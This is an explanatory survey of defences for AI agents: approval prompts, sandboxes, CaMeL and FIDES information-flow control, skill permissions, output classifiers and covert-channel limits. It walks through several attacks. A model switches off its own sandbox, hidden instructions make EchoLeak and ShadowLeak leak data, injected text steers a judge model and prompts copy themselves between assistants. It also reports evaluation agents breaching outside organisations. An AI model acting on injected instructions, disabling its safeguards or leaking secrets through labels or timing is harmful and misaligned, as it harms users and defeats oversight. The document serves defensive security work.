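Many coding agents ask for permission before they act. Adam and colleagues note that frequent requests cause alert fatigue, and that users may not understand the command they are asked to approve. A user who has already approved 200 file moves will probably not read the next request, even if it is to upload auth.json.

In 2024, Patil and colleagues proposed letting the agent act first and having the user judge the result, which they argued is often easier than judging a proposed action. This works only if the user can reverse a bad result. Their system, GoEX, was designed to undo actions, for instance by keeping a copy of an email before deleting it. Saving the state after every step would use a lot of computing resources, so they suggested saving one checkpoint per group of actions. A user could also require that the actions in a group either all succeed or have no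 effect.

Software can't undo everything:

| Action | Can the harness undo it? |
|---|---|
| Moving or renaming a file | Yes, with a record of the old location |
| Deleting or overwriting a file | Yes, if it made a copy first |
| Sending an email | Only briefly, if the email service allows it |
| Paying a stranger | Only if the bank or the recipient cooperates |
| Uploading auth.json | No, although the user can change the password |

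When an action can't be undone, Patil and colleagues instead limit the possible damage in advance. For example, a user might accept the risk that an agent sends a pizza to the wrong address, but deny the agent access to their bank account.

With the file-tidying skill, the harness could allow every file move without asking, record it, and hold any upload until the user approves it. The user would then answer one question about auth.json instead of 200 about photographs. Adam and colleagues' prototype does something similar for shell commands. It keeps a command's file changes in a temporary layer and checks them against the policy when the command finishes.

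A harness may still detect a violation only after the agent has sent messages that can't be unsent. Adam and colleagues suggest treating all the tool calls from one request as a single transaction, though they haven't built this. Such a system would have to hold back irreversible actions until the end, which isn't possible when, for example, the agent needs a reply to an email before it can continue.

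### Harm within the rules

A harmful action can also comply with every rule. With no network and access to only one folder, the file-tidying skill could still make the agent hide a tax return among old screenshots. A hotel-booking skill could favour the attacker's hotel using only the searches and bookings the task requires. Shi and colleagues say Progent can't prevent such attacks, and they left two of them out of their AgentDojo tests. Progent also doesn't cover harm in the agent's written answers.

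Permissions help least when one tool can do almost anything. A rule that allows a shell tool permits every command unless it also restricts the command's text, and such restrictions are unreliable because a command that deletes a file can be written in many ways. The operating system's limits on files and network access are more dependable because they apply however the command is written. Neither kind of limit detects when two permitted steps are dangerous together, such as copying a configuration file and publishing a project. To detect this, the harness would have to track where the data came from as the agent carries out its plan.

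### A switch within the model's reach

Isolation also doesn't help if the model can turn it off. NVD's *CVE-2026-42074 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, describes this flaw in OpenClaude, an open-source coding agent. Its tool for running shell commands had an option to disable the sandbox, and the harness let the model set that option. The default settings allowed commands to run without the sandbox. A hidden instruction could therefore make the model switch the sandbox off and run any command on the user's computer.

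The project's threat model classed the language model as untrusted, so the developers had recognised the danger in principle. The flaw's official record, MITRE's *OpenClaude* (2026), rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Version 0.5.1 fixed the flaw, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-42074* (2026) advises users to upgrade to it.

The same version fixed another flaw, which OSV's *CVE-2026-35570* attributes to checks in the wrong order. When OpenClaude was set to approve sandboxed commands automatically, it approved any command that no rule explicitly forbade before checking which files it would reach. A command could therefore use a path that started in a permitted folder but led outside it. Progent's order is safer because it considers prohibitions first and blocks whatever no rule allows, but a rule about folders still has to check where a path ends up. In both OpenClaude flaws, the harness let commands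 bypass an existing protection.

AI companies' own test environments also failed in 2026. OpenAI concluded in an August technical report that agents from one of its security evaluations had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. Before starting an agent, an operator can check for some of these mistakes by running tests such as SandboxEval's inside the sandbox and seeing whether any reach the outside world.

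## Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Limiting an agent's tools reduces the actions it can take, but a stranger's email can still influence which one it chooses, because an ordinary agent reads the email before deciding what to do next.

A stricter design lets a model read untrusted text but prevents that text from determining the next action. The defence doesn't depend on recognising attacks, so rewording an attack helps the attacker much less than it would against a scanner. The design works badly when the agent has to read the untrusted text to know what to do.

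### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of her latest email:

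1. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1.
2. The privileged model, which sees only that name, requests a summary of $VAR1.
3. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

If the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything. The instruction may end up in the summary, but the privileged model doesn't read the summary either. Willison allows the privileged model to read the quarantined model's output only if the controller has checked that it is one of a fixed list of categories.

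Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

### Sending Bob the document

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, points out a gap in the two-model pattern. It introduces CaMeL, which keeps the two models but also tracks where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025) reproduces the paper's main example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and mentions that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name.

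CaMeL's privileged model reads only this request and turns it into a program in a restricted form of Python. A simplified version might be:

```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
title = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time. The quarantined model extracts the title and the address from the notes, and the interpreter tags each value. According to the summary in *CaMeLoT* (2026), these tags record the value's sources and who may read it. The address came from the notes, so it inherits their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy.

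Suppose an attacker has added a line to the notes that tells AI assistants to email every file to a stranger. The program has no such step, and the line can't get one added because the privileged model never reads the notes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines this property, called control-flow integrity, as confining an agent to a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Data can affect which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes but can't create new ones.

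### A false address

The attacker could instead add a false email address for Bob. The quarantined model would return it, and the program would send the document to the attacker. The agent would have followed its plan exactly, so the control-flow integrity that the two-model pattern provides isn't enough to prevent the theft.

CaMeL can close the gap with a policy on the recipient. The tags show that the address came from the notes, which an attacker could have edited. If the user already trusts the address, CaMeL sends the email. If not, CaMeL can request the user's approval, but the user then has to notice that the address is wrong.

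An attacker could also leave Bob's address alone and change the title, so that the agent sends Bob a list of salaries. A check on the recipient would pass, because the address is Bob's. The salary list's tag for permitted readers can still stop the email if it doesn't include Bob.

CaMeL's protection against false data therefore depends on how good its policies are. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) criticises the policy CaMeL uses for payments in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks. That policy requires the recipient to come only from the user and to be allowed to see all the payment details.

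This policy is too strict if the user asks the agent to pay a bill whose account details are in the invoice. It would also be too strict for Bob's document, since his address is in the notes. But it is too lax if the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers and the agent looks up the price online. The policy sets no condition on the amount, so an attacker's web page could inflate the payment.

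### How other teams rate CaMeL

*SecureClaw* (2026) compares its own new system with CaMeL and with Progent, which writes a permission policy for each task. All three ran on the same AgentDojo tasks.

| System | Attacks that succeeded (of 629) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 97) |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 | 29 |
| Progent | 24 | 59 |
| SecureClaw | 4 | 59 |

CaMeL was the safest defence and the least useful. The comparison comes from a competing team, which had to adapt CaMeL's published code to its own test setup, so the 29 tasks CaMeL completed may understate what it can do. No attack on CaMeL succeeded, but the true success rate for similar attacks could still be as high as about 0.5 percent. Xiang and colleagues also point out that AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, whereas a real attacker could adapt to the defence.

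CaMeL's policy checks seem to account for much of its lost usefulness. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and it completed half as many with the checks on as with them off. CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task took 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens under CaMeL as with no defence.

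### A leak through the branch not taken

Garby and colleagues also found a flaw in how CaMeL tracks secrets. Suppose an outsider mustn't learn whether a bank balance is above some threshold. CaMeL blocks an email if the program sends it directly because the balance is high. It doesn't block a roundabout version, which might look like this:

```
rich = True
low = True
if balance > threshold:
    low = False
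if low:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(outsider, "The balance is high")
```

If the balance is high, the program sets `low` to False and so skips the line that changes `rich`. CaMeL tags a variable only when the program changes it, so `rich` never gets a secret tag and the email goes out, even though the value of `rich` now reveals the balance.

An attacker can't simply insert these lines, because the privileged model writes the program without reading the attacker's text. The flaw still matters to anyone relying on CaMeL's guarantee, which has no formal proof. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, and gave a software-checked proof that its labels don't miss leaks of this kind. The proof covers only the tracking, so someone still has to choose the right policy. An agent written in LLMbda resisted the attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs on the banking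 tasks, and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks.

### Labels that follow the conversation

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, has a more flexible planner than CaMeL, which writes the whole program in advance. FIDES chooses one action at a time and can read some results before choosing the next. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES labels both the data and the planner's context.

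An integrity label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). A confidentiality label can list the people who may read the data. As with SCS's labels, combined data gets the stricter label in both respects:

(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (max(i₁, i₂), R₁ ∩ R₂), where T < U

For example, suppose Ann, Bob and Carol may read the trusted minutes of a meeting, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read an untrusted report. A summary of both is untrusted, and only Bob and Carol may read it.

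When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it or have a quarantined model answer questions about it. It can also open the variable, but the planner's context then becomes untrusted. One policy allows consequential actions, such as payments, only from a trusted context. Another allows information to go only to people who have permission to read it.

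A planner can have three emails summarised and the summary posted on Slack without reading the emails itself. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-independent, because the same sequence of tool calls works whatever the emails contain. Creating a calendar event only if one of the emails requests a meeting is data-dependent, because the planner needs information from the emails before it can act.

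FIDES can handle the calendar task by restricting the quarantined model to answering yes or no. A choice among n answers carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit. That is too little to contain an instruction, so the policy can allow the planner to act on the answer. An attacker can still change a no to a yes and put a false meeting in the calendar, but can't use the answer to order a bank transfer. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their main tests, so the results below don't show how well this method works.

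### Tasks that FIDES gives up

With policies on, Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks on AgentDojo. They reviewed the results by hand and excluded cases that the policies permitted or that only altered text, so the zero means no attack broke a policy. With policies off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES and 152 against an ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted text prevented most of the attacks, and the policies were needed for the rest.

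The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four applications, the unprotected agent completed 84 percent of tasks and FIDES completed 50 percent. An ordinary agent with the policies added completed 42 percent, because it reads everything and its context soon becomes untrusted. With o1, which reasons better, FIDES's lead over that agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

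Some of the failures were intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Once the planner opens the file, the planner's context is untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment. About 44 percent of the banking tasks and 43 percent of the Slack tasks are data-dependent, compared with 5 percent of the office tasks and 10 percent of the travel tasks. Other failures were the model's own mistakes, such as confusing variable names.

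FIDES also completed a task that Costa and colleagues expected it to block. The user had asked the agent to change her password if it saw a suspicious transaction. The planner judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, without reading the untrusted description. Its context therefore stayed trusted, and FIDES allowed the password change.

### When the plan has to change

Fixed plans can fail even when nobody is attacking. In one of Xiang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for last week's sales figures, but the billing service has moved to a new web address. An agent with a fixed plan will keep calling the old address. In another, a user asks the agent to fix a program that fails its tests, and each failure determines what the agent should do next. By Xiang and colleagues' count, only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan or policy, so the benchmark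 may make fixed plans look more practical than they are.

One remedy is to write alternatives into the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) tests this with COBRA, a defence for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A model writes five plans with different strategies, then merges them into one program with fallbacks. The agent completed 105 of 361 tasks (29%) on its first attempt, compared with 78 (22%) when it had a single plan.

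Each alternative branch in a plan also gives an attacker another action to try to trigger. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. For example, if a plan contains a step to click "Accept" whenever a certain dialog box appears, a web page could display a fake one to make the agent follow that approved branch.

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for teams of agents that can write a new plan partway through a task. An agent that fails at a step may report only a reason from a fixed list. A planner receives that reason and a set of permitted repairs, but none of the agent's own text. The revised plan must satisfy the same policies as the original. A malicious agent can lie about why it failed, but if the list has 16 reasons, each report carries at most four bits of information.

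Mallick and colleagues tested Kaer on a benchmark they wrote themselves. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Kaer blocked 92 percent of attacks and completed 64 percent of ordinary tasks. ControlValve, an earlier defence, blocked 70 percent and completed 54 percent, and a system with no defence blocked 35 percent. Most of the attacks that beat Kaer used the agents' ordinary outputs, which its basic version doesn't check. In another comparison, adding a language model to check those outputs raised the share of attacks blocked from about 87 percent to 97 percent.

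A fixed list can also leave out information the planner needs. In the billing example, it might include the service's failure but not the new service's address. Xiang and colleagues would let more information through by having a model judge a structured description of the proposed change, such as the old and new addresses. The model would not read the page that suggested the change. They accept that a model can misjudge the change, so this offers no absolute guarantee.

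### Asking the user about the data

A system can also ask for the user's approval when a task depends on untrusted text. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential action. Under FIDES's policies, once the planner has opened the email, every action needs separate approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces an extension called PRUDENTIA, which can instead ask the user to endorse the email once for all ten actions. PRUDENTIA also gives the planner the policies, so that it can avoid opening untrusted text unnecessarily.

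With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59 percent of AgentDojo tasks without asking the user anything, compared with 50 percent for FIDES and 24 percent for an ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues argue that the ordinary agent is the fair baseline because agents such as GitHub Copilot do ask for approval. That baseline is reasonable for careful users, but others turn approvals off.

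A mistake also does more harm when the user endorses a whole email. If she skims the list and misses an eleventh item that an attacker added, she has authorised that too. The tests were designed on the assumption that a user would notice and stop any malicious action, so they don't measure this risk.

### Passing text between agents

Labels can also get lost when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents: one that coordinated the work, one that read a database, and one that sent messages. They asked the agents to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants, and hid an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider.

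The database agent and the coordinator both followed their plans, but the coordinator included the summary, with its hidden instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted, so its privileged model read the instruction and added the email to its plan. The system as a whole lacked control-flow integrity even though each agent had it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels. The 0.2 percent rate suggests that the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited this gap, but an attacker who knew about it could target it.

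### Text that is meant to instruct

All these designs depend on separating trusted text from untrusted text, and skills don't fit either category well. If the harness treats the file-tidying skill as trusted, the forwarding rule can influence CaMeL's plan, just as it could influence Progent's policy. CaMeL would then keep the agent to a plan that the attacker helped write. A policy on recipients might still block the upload, but control-flow integrity would not. Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude malicious instructions in trusted sources from the scope of their defence.

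If the harness treats the skill as untrusted, the privileged model never reads it. This keeps the forwarding rule out of the plan, but it also keeps out everything useful in the skill. A user often installs a skill because the agent doesn't know how to do the job, and a plan written from her request alone can't contain a procedure that neither she nor the model knows.

The separation does protect a trusted skill from the material it brings in. The privileged model can follow the news-summarising skill while the quarantined model reads the articles, so an article can't take over the agent.

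*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) describes installing a skill as giving it lasting authority to direct the agent without the user confirming each action. A defender can reduce the agent's access and the number of choices left to the skill, but removing every choice would make the skill pointless.

Existing agents restrict skills inconsistently. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), nothing in the skill format ensures that a skill's instructions match its description. A skill's author can list the tools it may use, and Claude Code applies that list, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, ignores it. *SkillGuard* (2026) proposes a fuller list of permissions that the harness enforces while the skill runs, though a dishonest author could still declare whatever permissions the attack needs.

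Permissions based on the user's request are harder for a skill's author to manipulate. *SkillScope* (2026) allows a sensitive action only if the user's current task both permits and requires it. In *RuntimeTickets* (2026), the host (the software that runs the agent) fixes the goal, the permitted recipients and a budget before the run. It assumes that an attacker can write every byte of the skill and influence any model that reads it, so nothing in the skill is used to set these limits. A defence succeeds only if it prevents the harmful effect and still lets a harmless version of the skill finish the task.

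### What a restricted skill could decide

For the file-tidying skill, the choices could be divided as follows when a user asks the agent to tidy her downloads folder.

| Decision | Who decides | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Which folder to change | User | Downloads |
| Which tools are available | Harness, from the user's request | List files, create folders, move files |
| How to group the files | Skill | By type, then by year |
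| What to call the new folders | Skill | Any name inside Downloads |
| Whether to open or delete files | User | No |
| What leaves the computer, and who receives it | User | Nothing |
| Whether the skill can change these limits | User | No |

A harness could enforce this by adding a trust level between FIDES's two, so that skills rank below the user but above outside data. Each argument of a tool call would have a minimum trust level. The destination of a file move could come from the skill, but the recipient of an upload would have to come from the user. The forwarding rule would then fail regardless of its wording, because the skill supplied the recipient. This scheme is a sketch and would need testing.

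Suppose the user does want her settings files sent to a colleague, Priya. The recipient now comes from the user, so the upload can go ahead. But if the skill chooses the files, it could include auth.json. To prevent that, the harness would also need either a confidentiality label showing that Priya may not read that file or a list of files the user has approved.

A stricter version could treat the skill purely as data:

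```
for file in list_files("~/Downloads"):
    group = ask_quarantined(skill_text, file.name,
                            options=["Photos", "Documents", "Settings"])
    move_file(file, "~/Downloads/" + group)
```

The quarantined model reads the skill but can return only one of three folder names. The forwarding rule can therefore put auth.json in the wrong folder but can't upload it. This works because tidying repeats one simple step that the planner can write without help. It wouldn't work for a skill that teaches the agent to prepare a company's accounts, because the user needs that skill to supply the order of the steps. The skill would have to choose among the permitted tools, and the harness could only limit what those tools can reach.

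These limits do least for skills whose product is a judgment, such as the hotel-booking skill that favours the attacker's hotel.

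## Outputs that do harm when they are read

Isolation limits what an agent's process can do, but it doesn't prevent harm that occurs when a person or another system reads the output. For example, a hotel-booking skill that favours the attacker's hotel can do harm from inside a sandbox, because the sandbox has to release the recommendation the user asked for.

The reader of an output may be a person, another model, the software that displays the text or some other program. The same text can be harmless to one reader and dangerous to another.

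### An image that carries a secret

Displaying a model's reply can send data to a stranger. Chat programs usually format a reply before showing it, and if it contains the web address of an image, the program may fetch the image automatically. The address can include extra text after the site's name, and the server that receives the request can record that text. Willison, whose blog has 41 posts on attacks that steal data through chatbots, describes this method as common.

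EchoLeak was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. The security company Aim Security discovered it. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack from public information:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about her work, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
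3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential details into an image address in its answer.
4. The employee's chat program displays the answer and requests the image.
5. The request delivers the details to the attacker's server.

The employee didn't have to click anything, and at most she would have noticed what looked like a broken image. The attack got past a classifier for prompt injections, a filter that removed links, and a list of sites the program could load images from. The list failed because it included a Microsoft service that fetched other addresses on request.

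Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, a month before Aim published its research, and reported no known attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's database gave it 7.5.

An inert viewer, which shows a reply as plain characters, would have stopped the attack at the fourth step. It loads no outside images, runs no scripts and fetches no previews, so nothing the model writes can trigger a request. Microsoft (2025) calls this kind of protection deterministic, because it works every time even though the model is unpredictable. According to a statement quoted by the security company Checkmarx, Google blocks the same route in Gemini with software that identifies external images and doesn't display them.

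Clickable links can also leak data, but only if the user clicks them. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw in which the reply contained a link with data from the user's inbox hidden in invisible characters. Microsoft fixed it in July 2024. Amazon dealt with a similar leak in its Q for Business assistant by no longer making links clickable.

Testers also need inert viewers, which display output without loading or running anything in it. Suppose an agent in a sandbox without network access writes an image address into its reply. If the tester opens the trace in an ordinary web page, her browser may make the network request that the sandbox would have blocked.

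Displaying output as inert text doesn't help if the agent can make the request itself. In the ShadowLeak attack, hidden instructions in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent look for sensitive data in the user's inbox and visit a web address containing that data. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, the request came from the service's computers, so the user's browser and her company's monitoring software might have no record of it. Preventing such requests would require limiting the agent's network access.

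### Advice that a person follows

A person can act on text that no software would react to. When Trend Micro tested ClawHavoc skills, GPT-4o sometimes kept asking the user to install a fake tool. A sandbox around the agent would not protect a user who then installed the tool on her own computer. Microsoft warns that an agent with email access could email phishing links to the user's colleagues. Those messages would pass the usual checks for forged senders because they would come from the user's account.

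Reddy and Gujral suggest telling users when an answer draws on an outside source. The software that retrieved the source should add this notice, since the model may leave it out. In EchoLeak, for example, the attacker instructed Copilot not to mention the email that carried the attack. A notice gives the user a reason to be careful, but she still has to judge whether the advice is good.

### Packages that arrive later

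Programs also read what agents write, especially code. Coding agents often choose packages, ready-made software that developers download from public registries. In *Trust Me, Import This* (May 2026), Liu, Hsu and colleagues examined whether a malicious skill could steer that choice.

They altered skills to favour a particular package, then gave five open models harmless Python tasks and counted how often the package appeared in the code, the installation commands or the list of required packages. On one set of tasks written by a language model, it appeared in 35 percent of answers from Phi-4-mini, 79 percent from Llama-3.1-8B, and 90 to 100 percent from three Qwen2.5-Coder models. On two sets of tasks taken from popular programming questions on Stack Overflow, the rates were 21 to 72 percent.

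Judging by the percentages, each Qwen model probably had only about 30 tasks in the first set, so the figures are rough. The study also didn't include commercial agents such as Claude Code. Still, a skill that gets its package into even a fifth of answers could affect many projects.

A trial run may show nothing worse than code that uses an unfamiliar package. The attacker can wait until after the test to publish the package or make it harmful. The harm begins when a developer or an automated build system installs it. Liu and colleagues used harmless packages and didn't measure installation, so their figures show how often the agents chose them but not how often an attack would succeed.

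They also submitted the skills to SandyClaw, Permiso's commercial sandbox, which at first classified the skills made for all five models as malicious. The team then revised one skill in response to SandyClaw's reasons. SandyClaw rated the revised skill "suspicious" and the run itself benign. The package still appeared in 66 percent of answers, down from 90 percent.

Liu and colleagues say that the revised skill bypassed SandyClaw. That seems too strong, because a marketplace could hold every suspicious skill for review. The benign result for the run is more important, and it may well have been accurate, since steering the choice of package does no damage until someone installs the package. SandyClaw also uses a language model to analyse skills, which may have contributed to the original detections.

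Before another program uses the code, a defender can have ordinary software extract the package names, compare them with an approved list, and hold anything unfamiliar for review. The list should specify exact versions, because an attacker could take over an approved package and release a harmful update.

### Prompts that copy themselves

A prompt injection can spread when another model reads an agent's output. A self-replicating prompt makes a model copy the prompt into its output, where the next model may read it and do the same.

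In a 2024 laboratory demonstration, researchers built AI email assistants and showed that a hostile email could make an assistant copy the hostile text into its reply. The recipient's assistant could then pass it on. The researchers called this Morris II, after the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988.

A simple model shows what an outbreak would depend on. If each affected assistant writes to k new assistants, and a share q of them copy the text onwards, each infection causes an average of

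R = k × q

further infections. With 20 recipients and a 4 percent chance of copying, R is 0.8, and an outbreak would end after five infections on average, including the first. If the chance rises to 10 percent, R is 2 and the number of new infections doubles at each step. An update to a popular model could therefore turn a prompt that soon dies out into one that keeps spreading.

A trial run of one agent can help estimate q, but k depends on how people use their assistants. The tester can also search the agent's output for long passages copied from its input. With email, this would raise many false alarms, because replies often quote the original message. Quoting can also carry a hostile instruction to the next assistant even when no model copies it. It is safer to mark the whole incoming message as untrusted, including the parts the sender's assistant wrote, and to keep that label when agents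 pass text to each other.

### A judge that reads the evidence

The trace of a trial run is also an output, and a language model often reads it to decide whether a skill is malicious. The trace may contain text from the skill, from files and web pages, and from an agent that the skill has influenced, so an attacker can write text for the judging model to read.

The same problem arises outside security testing. Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* gives the example of hidden text on a résumé website that makes an AI screening tool rank the résumé at the top. In *ALIBI* (September 2026), Choi, Jung and colleagues got Gemini 2.5 Pro to change 30 of its 35 "malicious" verdicts on malware to "benign". Even with a defensive prompt, 15 of the 35 verdicts were still changed to "benign".

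The judge should have no tools and should return only a verdict from a fixed list, so that a hostile trace can at most produce a wrong verdict. Ordinary software should also make whatever decisions it can from the system's own records. If those records show a decoy password leaving the sandbox, the judge shouldn't be able to clear the skill, whatever explanation the trace contains.

One way to do this is to let the judge raise the severity of a verdict but never lower it. The judge could not then correct false alarms from the fixed rules, so a person would have to review them.

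### Holding an output back

A harness can keep an output inside the sandbox until every check has finished. Microsoft describes a simple version in Outlook, where Copilot can draft an email but the user has to approve and send it.

Delayed release gives other checks time to work, though it catches nothing by itself. For example, software can look up the packages in a piece of code, or a second model can read the whole reply. Many chat services instead show each word as the model produces it, so the user may have read half the answer by the time a check finds something harmful. Delayed release makes the user wait, which may not matter for a report that took an hour to write but would be irritating in a conversation.

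### Output classifiers

An output classifier is a model that checks replies and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a well-documented example, are meant to stop users from obtaining dangerous information, particularly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote rules about what its models may discuss, generated artificial examples from them, and trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check replies.

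Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version also required 23.7 percent more computation and raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

Classifying replies separately from prompts turned out to be a weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes testers who got a model to refer to chemicals as food flavourings. The reply appeared harmless when classified without the prompt. The new classifier processes the prompt and reply together, so Glukhov and colleagues' theorem about filters that see only the output doesn't cover it.

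Running a large classifier on every exchange would take a lot of compute, so the final system works in two stages. A simple probe monitors the main model's internal activations in every exchange. It passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines both scores to make a decision.

The table compares four designs. A serious bypass means an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

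| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system: probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

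Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1 percent to computation, which is an impressive reduction. Most of the 87 percent fall in refusals that Anthropic reports, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, doesn't come from the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design for their comparison, it refused only 0.073 percent of traffic.

The improvement in security is also less certain than the table suggests. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious bypasses on average, with a 12 percent chance of one or none. Still, in over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found one method that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system. Expert testers outside the main programme did find such methods against the third design, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

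These classifiers check replies as the model writes them, so part of a harmful answer is released before they can stop it. In one evaluation, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if a classifier flagged the exchange at any point, and they acknowledge that this may understate the attacks' success. Holding back each reply until it has been fully checked would prevent the release of any part of a flagged answer.

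The results also don't show how well a classifier would catch other harmful outputs. A classifier can recognise a dangerous recipe from its content, especially if it also sees the request, but a biased hotel recommendation may look exactly like an honest one. A classifier also can't identify a new package as harmful if the attacker hasn't yet added the harmful code.

### Fixed formats

A harness can also restrict the form of an output. Reddy and Gujral recommend rejecting any output that doesn't keep to a safe subset of formatting or a fixed data structure. For example, a reply might have to consist of a date, a price and a product number. Ordinary software can check that the date is real and the product exists. But if the structure also has a comments field, the model can put any text there.

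Glukhov and colleagues describe a stricter method that uses approved templates. An email assistant might have one template for meeting requests and another for unpaid invoices, with blanks for the sender, the date and the amount. A model chooses the template, and software stores the details separately. The next model receives only the template and the names of the blanks, so an instruction hidden in the sender's name doesn't reach it.

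The designer can check every template in advance, but checking every sequence of templates that several programs might exchange would be much harder because the number of combinations grows quickly. The templates also exclude many harmless messages. If a customer writes about an unusual delivery problem, the assistant may have no template that fits.

### How many replies can leak a key

A fixed list of replies slows a leak without stopping it. Since a choice among n labels carries at most log₂ n bits, N replies can carry at most

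N × log₂ n bits.

An agent that sorts emails into eight categories can leak at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits per email. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would therefore take at least 86 emails (256 ÷ 3 ≈ 85.3). If the agent could write replies using the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, a single reply of 39 characters would be enough.

Anything else an outsider can observe adds to the capacity. Microsoft notes that an agent can leak one bit by calling or not calling a tool. Similarly, a missing reply works as a ninth label, and the timing of a reply can also carry information.

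| What the outsider can observe each time | Maximum bits | Replies needed for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 256 |
| One of eight labels | 3 | 86 |
| One of eight labels, or no reply | 3.17 | 81 |
| One of eight labels, at one of four times | 5 | 52 |
| One of 1,024 templates | 10 | 26 |

Releasing every reply on a fixed schedule removes the information in the timing, which is another use for delayed release.

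An operator who limits the number of replies should stop well before the 86th. After 80 replies an attacker could have 240 bits of the key, leaving 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can try very quickly. To keep at least 128 bits unknown, the operator would have to replace the key after 42 replies.

These are upper limits, reached only if the agent has access to the key and encodes it without mistakes, and the attacker sees every label. Keeping the key out of the agent's reach is much better protection than counting replies.

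### What the user gives up

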